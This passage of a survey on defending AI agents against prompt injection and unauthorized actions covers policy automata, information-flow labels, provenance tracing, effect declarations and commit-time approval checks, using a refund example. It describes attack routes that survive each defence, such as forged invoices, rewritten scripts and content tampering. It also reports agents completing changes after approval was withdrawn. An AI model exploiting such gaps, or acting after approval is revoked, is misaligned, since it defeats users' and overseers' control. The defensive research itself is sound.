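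The other feature is the semantic predicate, a yes-or-no question that a language model answers. Code can check that an email is going to Alice but not that it faithfully summarizes the notes. The judging model receives only the notes and the proposed email, not the full history of the agent's actions, so it reads less untrusted text. If an attacker still deceives it, the email could contain the wrong text but could only go to Alice, because the other conditions still apply.

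Sapien enforces a policy by converting it into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. The current state records the agent's progress. A proposed call may run only if the current state has a transition for that tool and every predicate on that transition returns true. When the call returns, Sapien moves to the next state and saves any result the policy needs later.

Sometimes a call fits more than one place in the policy. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox, and the policy does not fix the search terms. When the agent searches for "Bob", Sapien allows for the possibility that the search may belong to either subtask. After a second search, the agent forwards a message. The predicate for that step accepts only Acme's invoice, which rules out the possibility that the search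 for "Bob" belonged to the forwarding subtask. The agent's reply must then answer the message from Bob.

### The refund as a policy

With somewhat simplified field names, a Sapien-style policy for "refund the person who sent me money last week" could look like this.

```
list_transactions@history .
  send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_payer),
             amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def payment():
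    found = [t for t in history.result
             if t.incoming and in_last_week(t.date)]
    return found[0] if len(found) == 1 else None

def is_payer(value):
    p = payment()
    return p is not None and value == p.sender

def is_amount(value):
    p = payment()
    return p is not None and value == p.amount
```

The first expression requires the agent to read the history before it sends any money. The function `payment` finds the single incoming payment from last week, which is Dana's, and returns nothing if there was none or more than one. The two predicates compare the proposed recipient and amount with that payment. (`in_last_week` stands for a simple comparison of dates.)

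Suppose the planted memo misleads the agent into trying to pay the stranger before it pays Dana.

| Proposed call | Progress so far | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| list_transactions | nothing done | the policy permits it as the first call | runs, and Sapien saves the history |
| send_money to the stranger, $120 | history read | `is_payer` compares the stranger's account with Dana's and returns false | refused, with no change of state |
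| send_money to Dana, $120 | history read | both predicates return true | runs, and the policy is complete |
| send_money to Dana, $120, again | policy complete | no transition remains | refused |

When Sapien blocks the payment to the stranger, it identifies the argument that failed and gives the agent the predicate's code. This may be enough to return a misled agent to the user's task. The memo can still influence the agent, but the predicates never read it. The policy would also block a payment of $1,200 to Dana and any use of send_email.

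Taking the recipient and the amount from the same payment prevents an attacker from sending the user $5 and receiving Dana's $120. That attack would work if the predicates only checked that each value appeared somewhere in last week's history. The policy can also be too strict. It permits only one call to list_transactions, so the refund would fail if the bank returned the history a page at a time and Dana's payment was on the second page.

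### Results on AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with one restricted to a list of tools generated for each task. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They tested on AgentDojo, whose tasks mostly take fewer than five steps, and Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks can take dozens. In Toolathlon, agents use more than 600 tools to work with files and 32 applications, including GitHub and Google Workspace.

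The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that every semantic predicate would return true, and that a deferred policy based on text under the attacker's control would permit every tool. Automated checks settled most cases, in part by having another model search for an attack that the policy allowed, and the researchers decided the rest by hand. This test is stricter than an ordinary attack success rate because it does not measure how often a planted instruction fools the agent, so the agent's own resistance to manipulation does not count.

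| Test | Attack instances | Ruled out by tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all 97 tasks, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash only | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Because of cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon. The other three models ran a random subset of 20 tasks, and the range of 62 to 85 per cent comes from that subset. With 40 attack instances per model, the lowest and highest scores differ by nine attacks, which is weak evidence about which model writes the best policies.

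The Toolathlon results show more clearly what Sapien adds. On AgentDojo, a simple list of tools ruled out more than four-fifths of the attacks, because many of them need a tool that the user's task does not. Toolathlon has no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote their own and aimed them at tools and data that the task needs, as in the refund example. Sapien ruled out twice as many of these attacks as the tool list did, but about a third remained possible.

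More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of some text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker wants a rejection changed to a strong recommendation to hire. The agent would write to the correct file with the correct tool, and only the content would be wrong. A few other attacks succeeded because the generator wrote a loose policy when the policy language allowed a stricter one, for instance by specifying a folder but not the file. On AgentDojo, one attack goal, which is just to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounts for 36 per cent of the successes. It involves no tool call, so no policy on tool calls could prevent it.

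Sapien had little effect on how much legitimate work the agents completed. Each model finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On the full Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 4 per cent of its success rate without a policy. In the 20-task subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

Many of the failures happened because the generator had to guess what the data would look like. In one task, the user mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel", so the policy required that name, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another, the user asked the agent to update a standing order for rent, but the bank's software had stored it as a one-time payment, and the judging model rejected the update. Elsewhere, the generator left out a tool the agent needed for reading. These failures resulted from the generator's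 isolation. With access to the database, for example, it could have used the hotel's actual name.

After a refusal, agents on Toolathlon found an acceptable call within one retry 84 per cent of the time, but on AgentDojo an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals. Most of the AgentDojo refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, such as a new payment amount, so there was no other way to complete the task.

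The more detailed policy sometimes worked better than a list of tools. In a task based on an emailed to-do list, the tool-list generator left out send_email as too dangerous, so the agent could not send a reply that the email asked for. Sapien deferred the decision until the agent had read the email, then allowed a message only to the email's sender.

The main drawback is the extra time. The average AgentDojo task took between 66 and 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and between 12 and 62 without a policy. Writing the policy took about two-thirds of the time with Sapien. On the longer Toolathlon tasks, the average rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

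### One model policing another

In each of Sapien's runs, the same model served as both the agent and the generator that wrote the rules restraining it. Tiffany and colleagues answer the concern that this is circular by arguing that the two work under different conditions. The generator reads only the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent starts, so an attacker who plants text in an email cannot reach it. It also has a single, well-defined translation to do, while an agent can drift from its goal over many steps. Untrusted data does enter the checks later, as when Sapien compares a recipient with the payment history, but it cannot change the criteria.

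This is a good defense against prompt injection through retrieved content, but a policy can still go wrong in other ways. The generator may misinterpret the request, and if it is the same model as the agent, both may make the same mistake. Tool documentation is another possible weakness, because the generator reads it even when the user has connected the agent to a stranger's tool server. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented, whereas Zhu and Wang list malicious tool names and descriptions among the attacks that a gateway should expect.

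Deferral qualifies the reply further. When Bob asks the agent to do the tasks on his to-do list, the generator eventually reads a web page, which is the kind of text that isolation keeps out of the initial policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the resulting policy still reflects what Bob wants, because delegating the details to the page is equivalent to typing them himself. Anyone who can edit his list could add a malicious task without prompt injection. The alternative would be to allow every tool once the page had loaded, since any of them might be needed. Deferral is also more limited than the approach of Progent, a related system that can rewrite its rules after any tool call.

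The argument works well for a list that only Bob can edit. It is weaker for an inbox or a shared team document, where the user may want to delegate to some writers but not others. Sapien does not label text by author, so a stranger's line can shape the new policy as much as a colleague's. The user's request keeps untrusted text out of the policy only when the request itself describes the work. In Conseca's much smaller test, too, the agent could obey the planted email in only one task, where the user had told it to carry out requests in urgent emails.

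## Permission that depends on where the data came from

A system can treat text from a stranger differently from text from a colleague only if it records who wrote each. Some researchers base authorization on that record, arguing that outside text may supply facts a task needs, such as an amount or an address, but may not give the agent permission to do anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, takes a similar view of policies, which a user, an administrator or a developer sets and external content cannot expand.

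The underlying technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels as a program combines data, and checks them before the program does anything consequential.

### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced a piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may see it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both to agents. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A value z computed from x and y gets the label

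ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, called the join, picks the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted data mixed with untrusted data becomes untrusted, and public data mixed with secret data becomes secret.

A label can also be a list of people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If those same groups could write to the two documents, the summary's integrity label lists all four people, because any of them could have influenced it.

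Labels spread quickly through a language model because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input shaped its output. The cautious choice is to give the output the join of the labels on everything the model has processed. Once that includes one untrusted email, every call the model proposes is labeled untrusted too.

Costa and colleagues check two rules before a tool call runs. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of tool nor the arguments that matter. The confidentiality rule lets a call send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. It limits what a call can leak, but would not stop a planted instruction from triggering the call.

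### The refund with labels

In the refund example, the bank records who paid, how much and when. The payer types the memo.

| Data | Who could have influenced it | Integrity | Role in the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | the user | trusted | authorizes a refund |
| Account, amount and date of Dana's payment | the bank | trusted | supplies the recipient and the amount |
| Memo on the older payment | whoever made that payment | untrusted | cannot choose a recipient |
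| A model's summary of the whole history | the bank and every payer | untrusted | cannot choose a recipient |

The last row shows why a single label for the whole history is too coarse. If the agent read the memos alongside the bank's records, its context would become untrusted, and the integrity rule would stop it from paying even Dana. The system therefore has to label each field separately and keep the memos away from the model that chooses the calls.

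The confidentiality rule covers a different attack. Suppose a planted line causes the agent to copy the full payment history into the message that accompanies Dana's refund. Dana is allowed to see the record of her own payment but not the others, so the system would block the call.

### CaMeL: a program written before the data arrive

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. It develops the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. The planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a program. For the refund, a simplified program might be:

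```
history = list_transactions()
payment = only_incoming_payment(history, "last week")
send_money(recipient=payment.sender, amount=payment.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The planning model can refer to a value called `payment` but never receives its contents. The memo cannot add a step because the program is fully written before anything reads the memo.

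Some tasks require a model to read free text, for example to find the amount due in an emailed bill. The program sends such text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. An instruction planted in the bill could make this model return the wrong amount, but could not make it forward the user's mail.

The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a different sense of the word from the powers a token grants. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter derives its tags from those of the inputs, and it checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. If the quarantined model took an account number from a memo, the number would still be tagged with that origin when the program tried to pass it to send_money, and the policy could block the call.

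This strictness reduces the number of tasks an agent can finish. Citing the 2025 papers on CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that information-flow defences lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) ran CaMeL as a baseline for their own system. No attack succeeded, but with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, the agent completed 53 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 79 per cent without a defence. An average task took 49 seconds instead of 5. CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

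Scores that rival teams report for CaMeL should be treated with some caution. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, CaMeL completed 48 per cent of AgentDojo tasks in Wang and colleagues' run, but *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 per cent on the half of the benchmark it used for testing. Differences in how researchers adapt the system probably explain part of the gap. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn is easier to explain, because a program fixed in advance cannot respond to what the agent finds.

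### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, gives the planning model more freedom. It keeps the usual loop, in which the model receives each result before choosing the next call. When a tool returns a field with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. Trusted fields stay visible, so in the refund example the model could read Dana's account and the amount but not the memos.

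The model can use a variable's contents in two ways. It can have a quarantined model process the text and put the answer in another variable, or it can read the text directly, which makes the context untrusted and rules out most consequential tool calls from then on.

As a compromise, FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The planning model can request a yes-or-no answer and inspect only that. An attacker who wrote one of the emails could change the answer but could not fit an instruction into it. FIDES records the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source and still refuse free text. The AgentDojo tests did not include this feature, so they do not show how well it works.

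Costa and colleagues prove that such a system can prevent direct flows of secret data into public places. An observer may still learn something about the secret data from which calls the agent makes. If the agent emails a supplier only when the account balance is high, a supplier who receives an email can infer that the balance is high. Preventing such inferences would mean blocking almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

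In the 2025 tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off and, by the researchers' count, none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring reported three successful attacks with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting the runs. The researchers had marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack targets, so the result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence of how often developers would label their data correctly.

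Task completion fell from between 70 and 99 per cent, depending on the environment, to between 41 and 59 per cent. Adding the same checks to an ordinary agent reduced completion more in three of the four environments, and in Slack it left only 20 per cent of tasks completed. Hiding data in variables therefore lets an agent complete some tasks that strict labels would otherwise block.

### Protection without recognising the attack

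The best argument for this approach is that nobody has to distinguish an attack from ordinary text. A planted memo gets the same label whether it is polite, written in an unusual language, or worded like a notice from the bank, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

Defences that rely on recognising attacks often fail against persistent attackers. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers always got past a combination of two methods that train models to separate instructions from data. Attackers got past twelve other defences about as easily.

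The protection depends on correct labels and on software that preserves them as data moves, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts both among the components that the rest of the system must rely on. Data that passes between companies also needs proof of its origin, such as PAuth's signed envelopes. Labels protect the choice of action better than they protect its content. In FIDES, for example, an email could still trick the quarantined model into writing an empty summary, which would then be delivered to the right person.

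### When the user delegates to outside data

Labels do not easily handle requests like Bob's, to do whatever is on a to-do list. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls would complete it for all possible data. Bob's request is data-dependent because the list might require sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. The refund is not, because the agent always reads the history and then makes one payment, and a variable can hold the recipient.

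The FIDES paper classifies only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as data-dependent, but about 43 per cent of the tasks in both banking and Slack. Several of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment that the user wanted. A better model would not change this, because the rules of FIDES require the payment to be blocked.

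### Endorsement and declassification

Information-flow systems handle such cases with controlled exceptions. Endorsement changes the label on a piece of data from untrusted to trusted. Declassification lowers the data's confidentiality so that more people may receive it.

Prudentia, a system by Kolluri and colleagues, adds endorsement to FIDES. In their example, an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential call. An agent that reads the email without endorsement has to ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user once to endorse the email and then carry out all ten tasks. If no consequential call will follow, it can read the email without asking.

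With OpenAI's o4-mini, this reduced the number of requests to the user on completed AgentDojo tasks from 36.8 to 19.2, averaged over five runs. The completion rate was 73.2 per cent, slightly below FIDES's 75.7 per cent. No real users took part, and the researchers assumed that a person would approve every request needed to complete a task. Asking less often also carries a risk, because endorsement covers the whole email. If an attacker has added an eleventh task, the user has one chance to notice it before the agent treats it as an instruction.

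The user who told the agent to follow a to-do list is the natural person to endorse it. The policy's author can also allow limited exceptions in advance, as when FIDES accepts a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text. The model may request an endorsement, but neither the model nor whoever wrote the data can grant one.

Someone other than the user may hold the authority to declassify data. Being able to vouch for her own list does not entitle an employee to release her employer's salary records. FIDES's rules can allow a call to send private data to a new recipient if only trusted data influenced the decision to make the call, on the assumption that the user intended it. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify a whole document at once, because whether it is appropriate to share private information depends on the situation. Prudentia therefore asks the user about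 each call.

### Tracing an argument to its source

Two systems from 2026 are designed to be more selective about what outside data may do. Wang and colleagues' AuthGraph specifies in advance which tool may supply each important argument, then compares this with what the agent did. If the user wants a flight booked, the flight code has to come from the flight search. A code planted in a hotel listing fails the check, even if the user also asked for a hotel.

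AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40 to 1 per cent with GPT-4o, while task completion fell from 79 to 76 per cent. But Wang and colleagues exclude attacks planted in material that the user told the agent to act on. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository, using her details from a certain folder. Her file contains a planted instruction to invite someone else, and the agent follows it. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent stayed within its authority because the user chose to trust the folder.

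This argument works for "do what the email says", because the user is endorsing the email's instructions. It is much weaker in Alice's case, because the user trusted the folder only as a source for her address, not as a guide to whom to invite. The exclusion removed only two of 60 samples in the AgentDyn evaluation, but about 40 per cent of that benchmark's tasks involve some trust in outside data.

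*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of case by evaluating individual passages. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill asking for the same amount to be sent to another account as a service charge. Both payments use send_money and take their details from the bill, so neither a list of tools nor a single label for the document can distinguish them.

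1. It derives three limits on the task from the user's request and writes them in plain language.
2. As the agent reads, ARGUS adds each item to a graph that links it to the action that fetched it. A language model marks each passage as benign or anomalous. A charge justified "per compliance policy", for example, is anomalous unless the agent has retrieved such a policy.
3. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages that support it.
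4. If an argument rests on an anomalous passage, a model checks whether the benign passages alone would support it.
5. A final check compares the whole action with the limits from the user's request.

The researchers tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark, which combines 40 tasks with eight types of attack. GPT-4o mini served as both the agent and the checker. With ARGUS, the attack success rate fell from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent, while task completion without an attack fell from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent, a difference of two tasks. ARGUS prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it did not help the agent complete the user's task under attack, which happened in 34.1 per cent of runs with ARGUS and 38.4 per cent without it.

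This design also loses part of the advantage of labels, because a model again has to recognise suspicious text. Removing the step that marks passages raised the attack success rate to 25 per cent, so most of the protection comes from that step. The benchmark's developers then rewrote the attacks with full knowledge of the design. Overall success rose only to 5.9 per cent, but it reached 15 per cent for attacks hidden in messages from another agent. Each rewritten attack ran once, and an attacker with more attempts might do better.

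One of the rewritten attacks used a forged invoice that listed only the attacker's account. Every link in the graph was consistent, and the payment went through. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and checks on the issuer, because the graph can show that a number came from an invoice but not that the invoice is genuine.

### Trusted data and unauthorized actions

ARGUS's final check is necessary because good evidence for the values in a call does not show that the user wanted the call. Labels alone cannot replace such a check. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if there is a suspicious transaction. In some of Costa and colleagues' runs, the model saw the trusted amounts and dates, but the subject lines stayed hidden in variables. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was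 for. FIDES allowed the change because no untrusted data had influenced the decision, even though the user had authorized it only on a condition that the agent never properly checked.

Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not against a model's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS seems to have been such a mistake, and integrity labels would probably have marked everything the agent relied on as trusted.

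Labels would also fail to stop some wrong payments in the refund example. They block the payment to the stranger if his account number comes from the memo. But if he had sent the user $5 last week, the bank's own record would contain the same number, and the labels would mark it as trusted. They would also let the agent send Dana $1,200 instead of $120 if it took that figure from another entry in the history, such as a rent payment. And because the record of Dana's $120 payment is still accurate after the agent has refunded her, the labels would allow a second refund.

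## Permission for effects rather than tool calls

Provenance labels allow a second refund because they describe the data behind a payment but not its effect on the account. A user who asks for a refund wants Dana to receive $120 once, and probably doesn't care which function sends it. Some researchers therefore attach permission to effects. They think a system should work out the effect of each call and treat an approval as covering only that effect.

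### Calls and effects do not match one to one

If a policy requires the user's approval for send_money, an agent could still pay someone without that approval through the transfer form on the bank's website or with a shell command that contacts the bank's server. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an unfinished draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that every path to a protected effect should either enforce the same check or be unable to produce the effect. It would also tie each approval to the call's arguments, so approval for a refund of 12.00 could not authorize one of 1,200.00.

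One call can also have different effects at different times. The command `sh ./script.sh` runs whatever the script contains at that moment. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a flaw in the agent platform OpenClaw that let an approved command of this kind run after someone had rewritten the script. The command's text had not changed, so comparing the approved call with the executed call would have shown no difference. Similarly, a command that empties a folder may delete two files or two thousand, depending on what the folder holds.

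### What MCP's annotations tell a client

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, lets a server describe a tool's effects by marking it as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or open-world (able to interact with outside systems). Under the specification, these annotations are only advisory. A client has good reason not to base authorization on them, because a dishonest or careless server could mark a tool that moves money as read-only. Letting an annotation add a restriction is safer than letting it remove one. If a client asks the user before every call marked destructive, and a harmless tool is marked that way by mistake, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question.

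Even accurate annotations would be too coarse. The label "destructive" applies both to refunding Dana and to emptying the account, and it does not identify the account or the amount. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that servers widely provide annotations but that these do not describe a call's effects precisely enough.

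### Four types of effect

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effect types, each with a rule for the agent.

| Type | What the call does | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes an answer from its arguments alone | turn "next Friday" into a date | skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | reads data and changes nothing | list emails | do not repeat it unless something has changed |
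| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | move a calendar event | read the current state first |
| Destructive | deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | send an email | propose it and wait for confirmation |

Whether a call counts as a write or as destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the sender's mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the sender cannot undo what the recipients learn from it.

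The record of an agent's calls is called a trace. A trace is effect-safe if it meets three conditions:

1. every destructive call follows a proposal that the user confirmed;
2. no write that is unsafe to repeat occurs twice;
3. the agent reads the relevant state before every write.

Software can check these conditions by replaying the calls against the tools' declarations, so scoring needs no human or model judge. The conditions mostly concern how carefully the agent acts. If an agent read a calendar entry and then moved it without being asked, its trace would still be effect-safe. EffectWorld has a separate rule that fails a task if the agent alters anything outside the task's goal. That rule is easy to apply in a benchmark because the designers have written down each task's goal.

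The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 correct traces from the simulated office and 15,000 public examples of tool use. Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 test tasks. Training raised its success rate on those tasks from 53 to 99 per cent, and from 52 to 81 per cent on a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task and irrelevant tools. On a simulated online shop, whose tools never appeared in training, the success rate rose from 74 to 83 per cent.

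The model's habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to the shop. It had apparently learned to associate confirmation with the names of particular office tools, and adding effect types to the tool descriptions helped only a little. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested eight models with effect hints in MCP's vocabulary and found no measurable change in their behaviour. Effect declarations therefore seem more useful to a reference monitor than to the model, because the monitor can block a destructive call even if the model ignores the label.

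### A refund that goes out twice

Suppose the agent calls send_money to pay Dana $120. The bank makes the transfer, but its reply is lost and the agent gets a timeout error. The agent tries again, and Dana ends up with $240. No attacker was involved, and both calls had the correct recipient and amount. Three properties of the call explain what went wrong and what could have prevented it.

The footprint of a call is the set of resources it reads and writes. A transfer changes the user's balance, Dana's balance and the payment history, and list_transactions reads that history. Because the footprints overlap, software can determine that the agent's copy of the history may be out of date after the timeout. Reading the history again could show whether the first payment went through, but the result would be unreliable if the bank records payments with a delay.

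A call is idempotent if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. If an idempotent call changes a state s to f(s), then f(f(s)) = f(s). Setting a standing order to $1,200 is idempotent, since a second attempt sets it to the same figure. A $120 transfer is not idempotent, because making it twice takes a balance of $1,000 to $880 and then to $760.

Services can make retrying a transfer safe by using an idempotency key, an identifier the agent's software attaches to the request. The bank stores the key with the result and returns that result if the same key arrives again, much as Vuppala's imagined system returns the original tracking number. The key has to identify the refund, because a new key for each attempt would make the retry look like a new payment. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li (2026) in which leading models repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes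 where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. In one of the study's comparisons, idempotency keys reduced repeated writes from 28 to 4 per cent.

Reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state, and it is independent of idempotence.

| | Safe to repeat | Acts again when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Correctable later | move a calendar event | create a calendar event |
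| Cannot be taken back | cancel an order | send an email, send money |

The refund is in the worst cell. The user can ask Dana to return the extra $120, but that would be a new payment and would depend on Dana's cooperation. Engineers call this kind of repair "compensation", as distinct from a "rollback", which restores the old state directly.

### Learning effects from documents and behaviour

Someone has to write all these declarations and update them when a tool changes. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write them as contracts. The contracts follow the planning systems of the 1970s in describing an action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects (what becomes true after it). For example, updating a calendar event requires the event's identifier and produces an updated event. Each contract also has a risk label and can include a cost.

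The models received different amounts of evidence, from a tool's name alone to its full documentation plus execution traces of the state before and after each call. The traces revealed effects that the documentation omitted. Using the documentation, several models correctly described a calendar search as producing a list of events, but the next tool in the task needed one event's identifier. A filter meant to show the agent its next tool picked the right one in 84.1 per cent of 283 steps when the contracts were based on documentation, and in every step when the best models' contracts also drew on traces.

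In the main test, agents attempted 102 calendar, email and document tasks with a registry of 100 synthetic tools. Averaged over four models, they completed 98 per cent of tasks when the filter used learned contracts and 99 per cent when it used contracts written by hand. With all 100 tools visible, they completed 77.5 per cent. The learned contracts also reduced the text the models processed to about a tenth.

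These contracts were designed for choosing the next useful tool, which is easier than deciding what an agent may do. An "effect" here is mostly information that the next step needs, and a contract can omit a harmful side effect and still be good enough for planning. The risk labels, which matter more for authorization, were correct only about two-thirds of the time on average, even with full documentation. Babu and Iyer recommend human review of contracts for tools that send, delete or share. They also acknowledge that their tools only simulated execution and that real traces may not contain a tool's rare effects.

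*CAREFUL-Bench* ran each of 128 functions in simulators and compared the state before and after. This showed which functions wrote data, what they changed, and whether a repeated call changed anything more. It could not show which writes were destructive, so two people and two language models labelled the writes separately. They agreed on 38 of 49. They disagreed about whether overwriting a file is a deletion and whether filing a support ticket counts as reaching other people. The paper treated a function as destructive if any of the four labelled it destructive, which is a sensible default for safety but leads to more requests for confirmation.

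### Between approval and execution

An agent often receives approval well before it acts, and the approval may lapse in the meantime. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent prepares a software deployment, and then the owner withdraws the only approval for it. The software and its destination are unchanged, so a check that compares versions passes and the deployment goes ahead.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which applies the decisive check at the moment when a change becomes permanent. Five conditions must hold at that moment.

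| Condition | What must be true | Applied to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | someone with authority has approved this exact effect, and the approval still stands | the user has approved $120 for Dana |
| Premises | the facts that the approval depends on are still true | the history shows Dana's payment and no refund yet |
| Dependencies | earlier steps that the effect must wait for are complete | the bank's fraud check has finished |
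| Binding | the request about to run matches the approved effect | the recipient, amount and operation are the same |
| Eligibility | this run of the agent may still act | the user has not cancelled the task |

The premise that no refund has been sent yet would stop the second payment to Dana. The framework does not automatically invalidate an approval after it is used, so the policy's author has to include this premise or declare the approval single-use.

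All five conditions must hold within one justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later withdraws the second approval. A check that tests each condition separately could pass the change, because the first approval is still live and the second names the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8. The correct test is ∃J ∀c, meaning that there is a single justification J in which every condition c holds. The faulty test is ∀c ∃J, which allows a different justification to satisfy each condition. This kind of mixing has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed.

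The final check and the change have to happen in one indivisible step, or an approval could become invalid between them. A single service can do this with an ordinary database lock. If another company's service holds the approvals, that service can issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use right to carry out the exact effect. The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the user then withdraws the original approval.

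Seventeen published security advisories describe these problems in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, one product showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments, and another let an approval for one machine apply to a different machine. In the other five, the facts changed after the approval, but the product still treated it as valid, as with the rewritten script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the count does not indicate how common such flaws are across agents.

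### Five models and a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether the models themselves would notice such changes. The instructions allowed a model to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In each of 18 tasks, the owner changed something partway through, for example by withdrawing approval or updating a record. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and an unauthorized effect in place when the service did no final check.

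| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some requests, so its results come from a selected set of runs. Many of the failures in the first column were unavoidable, since an agent without a signal could not have known that the owner had withdrawn an approval. But the agents could have discovered 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary reading tools. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases, and Gemma in 13. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only when the model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol usually did.

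A notice cannot help if the change comes after the agent last looks. When the service applied the five conditions itself, no unauthorized change went through, but this result was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. A separate coding experiment is more informative about what happens after a refusal. Three models tried to publish code to a production system after the owner had secretly withdrawn approval. In 11 of 12 runs, the service refused and the agent instead published to a test system, which had its own approval and was named in the instructions as the fallback. The agents continued the task partly because the designers had provided this alternative.

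The extra checking added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorizer that enforced the same rules.

### Histories that look the same

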